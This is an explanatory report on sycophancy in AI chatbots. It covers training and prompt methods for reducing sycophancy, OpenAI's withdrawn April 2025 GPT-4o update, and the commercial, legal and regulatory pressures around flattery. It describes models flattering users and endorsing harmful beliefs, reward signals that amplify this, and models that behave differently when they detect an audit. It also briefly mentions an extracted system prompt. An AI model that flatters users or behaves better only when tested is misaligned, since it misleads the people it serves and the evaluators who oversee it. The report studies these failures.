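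The researchers trained models with different judges, each a language model with written grading instructions. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had a model write one set of instructions that prioritised it and another that prioritised its opposite. Their requests for these instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still included rewarding responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

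They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with each set. The models agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when the judge prioritised the value and 36.93% when it prioritised the opposite. The difference of 2.95 points is small, but it had the same sign for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways.

Changing the judge's instructions is a weaker fix than the 2.95-point difference makes it look. A model trained with neutral instructions agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, and instructions that prioritised the opposite value lowered that rate by only about one point. Most of the difference came from bad instructions that raised the rate. It is probably worth checking a judge's instructions for accidental rewards for agreement, but rewriting neutral ones probably won't help much.

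The same study cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic and less accurate. Warmth training also changes a model's tone and much else, and undoing one of its effects need not undo the others, so this finding doesn't show that training against sycophancy makes a model more accurate.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing it is the easiest fix because it requires no training. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as having a more limited effect than changes in post-training, though it gives no figure for either.

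System prompts can also make sycophancy worse. Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the prompt. The Meta researchers imitated this by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points.

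The users and their profiles were artificial, so these numbers don't measure how often real assistants flatter the people they remember. But the average effect is more than twice the difference between the two kinds of judge. A company could reduce sycophancy in training and then lose some of the improvement by adding a memory feature.

Prompts are especially useful for research because they allow a clean comparison. The model has exactly the same parameters with and without the prompt, so any difference must come from the prompt. Running a set of capability tests in both conditions would also take little extra work.

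### GPT-5's reward for less sycophantic responses

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy mainly by changing how it trained GPT-5. It took conversations like those people have with ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This signal penalises flattery directly, whereas training on thumbs-up ratings can reward it by accident.

OpenAI tested the result on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better:

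| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main (answers quickly) | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasons before answering) | 0.040 |

OpenAI also scored a random sample of responses from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest version of GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Because the baseline was the latest GPT-4o, the improvement isn't just a recovery from the withdrawn update.

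These improvements are large, and the A/B test suggests they are not specific to the test questions. But they reflect the whole change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the two models differed in far more than one reward signal. The share of factual claims that were false or partly false was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and gpt-5-main was slightly more accurate on a test of factual questions (46% against 44%). OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model to handle dangerous requests. In some ways gpt-5-main was worse, including at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

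Any of these changes could have affected sycophancy, and OpenAI reports no second gpt-5-main trained without the reward signal.

The two GPT-5 models offer weak evidence that deliberate training caused much of the improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI trained both against sycophancy, and gpt-5-thinking is the more capable of the two, with 55% on the same factual test. Yet its sycophancy score is only 0.012 lower than gpt-5-main's, while the gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main is 0.093. If greater capability explained most of the improvement, the two GPT-5 scores might be expected to differ more. This is far from conclusive, since both scores are already low and the models differ in several ways.

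OpenAI could have published better evidence on sycophancy, for which the same system card reports only comparisons between whole models. For OpenAI's new approach to dangerous requests, the card mentions controlled internal experiments as well as a comparison with an older model, and it reports that both safety and helpfulness improved.

The system card doesn't say whether the scorer that supplied the reward also graded the final tests. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only what that scorer counts as sycophancy and kept other forms of it. That would help explain why the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

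### What later system cards report

Anthropic measures sycophancy as part of the same kind of simulated audit it ran on Sonnet 5, and a separate model scores the results. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, a typical audit has about 2,300 sessions and covers roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The auditing model can write the system prompt, write text as the tested model, and go back to try a different approach.

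The Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on Anthropic's claims. The range includes both Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and Opus 4.5, its largest at the time, so size doesn't seem to have been decisive. But these were also new models, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one for GPT-5.

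Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, after training on relationship scenarios, showed half as much sycophancy in relationship advice as Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's broad audit, however, its sycophancy score was very similar to those of earlier Anthropic models, according to the press report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Expert testers also found that it tended to give in when they pushed back, which is close to what the relationship training was meant to prevent.

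The training may have worked mainly in the situations it covered, or the audit score may already have been so low that it could hardly fall further.

Later models don't show steady progress in overall audit results. Opus 5 had Anthropic's best results when it came out in July 2026, but Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression in September. These results combine many behaviours, so sycophancy could have moved in the opposite direction. For sycophancy itself, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 (June 2026) as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6.

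Audit scores may also be getting harder to trust, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and might behave better when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it. Measurements on real conversations, such as those in OpenAI's A/B test, avoid most of this problem.

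OpenAI has since given more prominence to other risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with seven main safety findings, on topics such as hacking, resistance to manipulation and unauthorised actions, but none is about sycophancy. OpenAI does test for emotional reliance, a related problem in which users become too dependent on the model, and Astra did better than its predecessor in simulated conversations. OpenAI also says that its alignment work on Astra spans every stage of training. That may well be the right approach if sycophancy appears as early as Yang and colleagues found, but it makes the effect of any single method even harder to isolate.

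### Measured effects by method

Most of these methods have been tested only for their effect on sycophancy. Without capability scores, we can't say whether they raise capability, lower it or leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues saw instruction-following drop when they trained against other alignment failures, which is some reason to expect side effects.

There is even less information on usefulness, since none of the studies asked customers which version they preferred. The closest evidence is the complaint from Sonnet 5's testers about a cooler tone.

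In the table, a dash means that none of the works named above gives a result for that method.

| Method | Sycophancy | Capability | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (three small open models) | Between −5.8 and +7.2 points | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (OLMo 3) | Opinion +11.7 points, factual +4.1, social −1.1 | – | – |
| Synthetic data (rerun on Gemma 2) | Down 42 points on AI research in the 2B model, unchanged in the 9B model | – | – |
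| Pinpoint tuning (rerun on Gemma 2) | Changes of less than 1.5 points on three opinion tests | Preserved in the original study, according to O'Brien and colleagues | – |
| Tuning selected neurons (Gemma 2) | Down 15 to 41 points on two topics, up 12 to 29 on politics | – | – |
| Steering (three small open models) | Down 5 to 11 points out of 100 | No capability test; coherence changed by −3.0 to +0.2 points | – |
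| Removing sycophantic training data | – | – | – |
| Judge instructions that prioritise the opposite value (Llama 3.2 3B) | Down 1 point from neutral instructions | – | – |
| Training for warmth | Up | Accuracy down | – |
| System prompt against sycophancy (GPT-4o) | Smaller effect than post-training, no figure | – | – |
| Sycophancy score as reward (GPT-5) | Down 64% offline and 69% to 75% online, but the whole model changed | Factual accuracy up slightly, but the whole model changed | – |
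| Relationship scenarios (Claude Opus 4.7) | Halved in relationship advice, similar in the broad audit, but the whole model changed | – | – |

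## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its reversal

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Much of what the company knew before the launch is now public, including how users responded in tests, so the case offers some evidence about usefulness, which studies of training methods mostly leave out.

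OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the far more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. In November, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described the same events from inside the company. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI's accounts are on the record, but they come from a company explaining its own mistake. The anonymous claims are harder to check, and some go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted.

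### Several changes in one update

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into a single model and then evaluates it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour the more agreeable response. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

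A new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched, because training responds to the total. Suppose user ratings make up a share $w$ of the reward:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

Take the user who is about to quit their job without a plan. In this invented example, a frank response gets 0.7 from the primary signal and 0.4 from the ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8. The flattering response's advantage is

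$$d = (1-w)(0.5-0.7) + w(0.8-0.4) = 0.6w - 0.2$$

Without the ratings, the frank response scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. Once the ratings make up more than a third of the reward, training favours the flattering response, even though the frank one still scores higher on the primary signal.

It isn't very reassuring that each change looked fine alone. In the example, two changes that each add 0.2 to $w$ are harmless separately ($d = -0.08$) but harmful together ($d = +0.04$). OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy, so one of the changes could have increased it without anyone noticing.

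OpenAI has not published a comparison that leaves out one change at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update afterwards blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. This fits OpenAI's statement of 29 April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI was more cautious and attributed the problem to several changes. It added that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

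The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the system message the update launched with had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this prompt, and that it told the model to "match the user's vibe". Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update lists the launch prompt among the causes.

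### What each check reported

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different method for improving science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them with some users. A version known internally as HH stood out.

| Check | Result for HH | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
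| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | OpenAI |
| Intelligence and safety scores | Among the highest of the candidates | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| A/B test: users' preferences | Users seemed to like it | OpenAI, and four employees interviewed by the Times |
| A/B test: return visits | Users were more likely to come back daily | Four employees interviewed by the Times |
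| Hands-on testing by experts (the "vibe check") | It felt slightly off | OpenAI |
| The same vibe check | Too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user | A member of the team that ran it, interviewed by the Times |
| Deployment test for sycophancy | None existed | OpenAI |

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model's help, so they were unlikely to detect flattery that harmed users themselves.

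The A/B test had a different weakness because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used for the new reward signal. User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first through the reward signal and again when OpenAI picked the candidate that users liked best.

Return visits may not be a much better guide. On 29 April, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH also did better on daily return visits, which depend on more than a user's reaction to one response. If people come back because a chatbot flatters them, measuring over a longer period won't necessarily solve the problem. However, the A/B test may have been too short to show people getting tired of the flattery.

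The expert testers were right, but it is unclear how explicit their warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. Otherwise, OpenAI's account understates what its staff knew. The difference matters because launching a model that the company's own specialists had identified as sycophantic is a worse misjudgement than launching one that feels slightly off.

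OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between launching an update with good test results and holding it back because of some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already told them "don't be sycophantic", and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. But an existing test might have missed the problem. The opinion questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022 test whether a model repeats the user's view, whereas people complained about the April update mainly because it praised and validated them.

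### From launch to reversal

The update lasted less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout.
- On Friday 25 April, it completed the rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- By Saturday 26 April, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix, as The Decoder (2025) reported.
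- On Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI published its first account that night.

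Some of the examples users posted were funny. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. When someone claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT told them it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

Despite the complaints, the A/B test may have been right about the average user, and OpenAI may well have withdrawn a version that most people preferred to the one before it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and OpenAI has published no figures on how satisfied everyone else was. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality (VentureBeat, 2025).

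### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its 29 April account describes as having "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. They cite a public post by Altman saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". eWeek also linked the problem to the March update at the time. GG could be more balanced than HH and still too flattering, but nobody has published sycophancy scores for the two versions.

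Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because the March update had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. They don't attribute this motive to a particular source, and OpenAI doesn't discuss restoring a still earlier version in either of its two accounts.

OpenAI's release notes of 27 March describe gains in solving technical problems and in writing code that compiles and runs consistently. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that GG had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between responses from anonymous models. This popularity also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep it.

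Before the March update, the last GPT-4o update in the release notes was on 29 January, and it also improved maths, science and coding. Going back to it would therefore have undone only about two months of improvements. The notes include no test scores for the March update, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss would have been.

OpenAI had probably already given up some capability by withdrawing HH. The release notes for 25 April mention better problem-solving in science and maths, although Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. If the Times is right about the motive, OpenAI was willing to lose one month's gains to remove the worst flattery, but not three months' gains to remove more.

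This trade-off does not depend on whether sycophancy correlates with capability across models. Even if the two were completely unrelated, OpenAI would still have lost the March gains by going back to the January version, because the better coding and the extra flattery came in the same version.

Other fixes would have reduced sycophancy without the loss of capability. OpenAI could have retrained the update without the new reward signal, but training and testing another version would have taken time, and the company wanted a fix within days. Changing the system prompt was quick, but Jang called system prompts too blunt a tool for behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. Because OpenAI needed a fast fix, reducing sycophancy also meant losing capability.

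### Training on user preferences without a gain in capability

OpenAI relied on user feedback long before April 2025. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Employees called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices.

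People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices had not improved much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and went to the top of the leaderboard. One person said this training gave daily use a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

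If this is accurate, the method had a large effect on usefulness ($\Delta U$) and little effect on capability ($\Delta C$). The evidence is anonymous and includes no scores, and it isn't clear which other versions these were compared with. The models also came about a year before HH and were trained on choices between two responses rather than thumbs-up ratings, so the evidence doesn't show how the new reward signal affected HH's capability.

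In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer a new GPT-4o update and that it was "not a new frontier-class model". The company said it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but was still researching how to measure such changes.

LUPO therefore looks like an example of product work that leaves capability roughly unchanged. It probably made alignment worse, but a method that improved alignment could have just as little effect on capability and be just as commercial.

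### Amplifying an existing tendency

The incident seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training. If OpenAI is right, changing the reward signals in the last stage of training made a popular model much more sycophantic.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also finds that sycophancy usually appears early. In OLMo 3 7B, one measure of yielding to the user rose from 0.24 to 0.59 as instruction data entered the later part of pre-training. In Apertus v1 8B, the same measure stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training then made the Instruct version of OLMo 3 less likely to yield and the Think version more likely, by roughly 0.15 or less.

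But which training stage seems to cause sycophancy depends partly on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during preference training. On the opinion test used by Yang and colleagues, the same stage raised the same model's score by only 2.2 points.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. In their analysis, training on a reward reweights the responses a model would already give:

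$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to message $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If there are only two kinds of response, and each kind has a fixed reward, this simplifies to

$$\text{new odds of flattery} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta d}$$

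where $d$ is the flattering response's advantage, as in the example of the user quitting their job.

Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the model starts out flattering this user 30% of the time. With the primary signal alone, $d$ is −0.2 and the rate falls to 5.5%. If user ratings make up half the reward, $d$ is +0.1 and the rate rises to 54%. But if the model starts out flattering the user only 1% of the time, the same reward raises the rate to 2.7%. The reward determines whether sycophancy grows or shrinks, but the final rate also depends on how much sycophancy the model learned in earlier training.

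OpenAI's description fits this explanation well, since a signal can only hold sycophancy in check if the model already tends towards it. But the explanation remains an inference, because the formula describes idealised training that reaches its optimum, and OpenAI has not published sycophancy scores for GPT-4o at each stage.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty might have prevented a jump like the one in April, but it is not designed to remove the sycophancy a model already has.

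### The changes OpenAI promised

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The account of 2 May concentrates on how the company approves new models. OpenAI said it would:

1. treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
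2. add sycophancy tests to the deployment process;
3. give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
4. let volunteers try some models before launch and give direct feedback;
5. improve its offline tests and A/B experiments;
6. test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
7. announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches matters most, because under that rule the testers' unease could have been enough to stop HH. It is also hard to verify, since the public rarely hears about models a company decides not to release.

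According to the Journal, OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and devoted more resources to the problem. When it released GPT-5 that August, it published sycophancy scores that were much better than GPT-4o's. The company says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence, but it hasn't published how much weight that feedback gets.

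In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also listed open questions, including who had approved the April update and what the company had known about the risk beforehand.

Having more people try HH before launch would not have been enough to stop its release, because the users who tried it liked it. Volunteer testers could help if OpenAI asks them whether the model challenged a bad plan or praised work that didn't deserve it, and acts on their answers even when the model is popular.

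## Commercial pressure for and against sycophancy

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update because the users who tried it had liked it, and withdrew it within days because other users mocked it. So commercial pressure can push a company towards sycophancy as well as away from it. Some customers want less sycophantic models, but others complain when a model stops flattering them. This complicates the suspicion that work against sycophancy is ordinary product development that companies would do anyway.

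### What people prefer when they can't check the answer

The clearest experimental evidence that people like flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which shares several authors with ELEPHANT. The paper first compared 11 models with people by counting how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. That would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%.

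They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where an internet forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

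The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dilemma | Imagined dilemma, human or AI source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
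| Intention to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants preferred the sycophantic replies even though those replies made them less willing to apologise. Some called the model that had endorsed them "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues also report a 13% increase in people's average rating of their intention to come back, which rose from about 4.7 to about 5.3 in the live chat. The experiments didn't track whether anyone did come back. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the April update, did track return visits, and its result was in the same direction.

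The experiments are weaker evidence of what a company would lose by training against sycophancy, because they had no neutral condition. Participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. But a less sycophantic model could sympathise with people and then ask how the other person sees the quarrel, without telling them that they are wrong. We don't know how many customers would prefer flattery to such a reply.

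A friendly tone may not make up for the missing endorsement, though. One of the imagined-dilemma experiments compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Warmth had no significant effect of its own on the quality ratings or on people's intention to come back.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone probably won't reduce it. Their experiments support the claim about users' preferences, but couldn't measure what a company loses through a scandal, a lawsuit or customers leaving after bad advice.

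### What raters prefer when an answer can be wrong

People are less fond of agreement when it means accepting something false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including whether they were truthful and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers then used the features to predict the workers' choices:

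$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The effect size $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. If two responses differ only in a feature with an effect size of 0.24, the one with more of it is preferred 56% of the time. No feature had a much larger effect than this.

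Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response the workers chose, but the workers also favoured truthful responses. Agreeing with a user's false belief therefore makes a response more appealing to them in one respect and less appealing in another, because it matches the user's views but is untrue.

A second experiment tested this conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that explained why the misconception was wrong and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers had no internet access and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show how hard it is to spot a well-written falsehood rather than how much people enjoy being told they are right.

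A model can learn these mistakes in training. Claude 2's preference model predicted which response a judge would prefer, and its predictions supplied a reward signal. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply higher than a detailed correction 45% of the time. When the correction came with no explanation, it scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

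Paid raters may also be a poor guide to what customers prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta study that found only a modest preference for agreement in human choices, also compared low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. In HH-RLHF, where crowd workers played the part of the user, the preference for the more agreeable response was 12.5 points when the stakes were low and 2.9 when they were high. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on responses to their own messages, it rose from 7.8 points to 16.3. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but Chatbot Arena is closer to a company's A/B test.

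### GPT-5 and the return to user signals

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Complaints filled Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost a model they relied on at work, and others felt they had lost a companion. Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

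It is unclear how much of this anger was about sycophancy. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. About a third described the model as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. The posts came from people who cared enough to write about a chatbot, so we can't infer from them what the average customer thought. Users also objected to the lack of notice, and some suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models.

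Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the two models with psychiatrists from Stanford University that October. They found that GPT-5, the model users were complaining about, was better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

In the same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". OpenAI had reportedly used this label in the spring for its effort against sycophancy, but this time the reason was that users weren't connecting with the safer model. Four employees told the Times that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around then, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again because OpenAI had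 mitigated the serious mental health problems.

A target for daily use can conflict with users' wellbeing. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it gave OpenAI reason to doubt that more use is always a good sign.

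On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. It asked them to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation and to delay other products, according to AP, citing the Wall Street Journal. Google had released a strong competitor, Gemini 3, a few weeks earlier. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing a later Journal story, reports that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals" and a place at the top of LM Arena.

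Tangermann takes this to mean more engagement even if it leads to more sycophancy. That is possible, since OpenAI blamed user feedback for part of the April problem. But OpenAI had also learned to use a sycophancy score as a reward signal, and it could have combined that score with more user feedback. The memo is good evidence of the pressure on OpenAI's staff, but finding out whether that pressure made later models more sycophantic would require comparing them with GPT-5 on the same test.

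### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave commercial reasons. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and feedback from users who liked it had already shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI said software developers could still use GPT-4o.

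The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

The same article reports that, according to people briefed on the decision, officials were withdrawing the model partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason missing from OpenAI's announcement. People involved in training GPT-4o said OpenAI's staff credited it with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The model had therefore been commercially valuable, but by early 2026 most of those users had moved on and the legal risk remained.

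More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement called it a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of the model. OpenAI withdrew the model anyway but promised fewer "preachy" responses in future models.

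### Ridicule, lawsuits and regulators

Ridicule is the fastest pressure against sycophancy. In April 2025, users' mockery made OpenAI act in about two days. But people share flattery that is absurd enough to be funny, so a company can avoid most of the ridicule by removing the worst examples. Most of the mockery was about the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, but the March version it restored was also sycophantic by several accounts.

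Lawsuits concern a much smaller group of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users, too few to affect the average rating even if the new model harmed all of them. But a single serious case can lead to a lawsuit, so a company can face large legal costs from a model that did well in all its tests with users.

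Adam Raine, a California teenager, discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August, and seven more suits followed on 6 November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to the press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act.

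On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers records on how the company keeps users engaged and mentions sycophancy by name. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The company had filed confidentially to go public about a week earlier, so prospective investors had reason to care about its answers.

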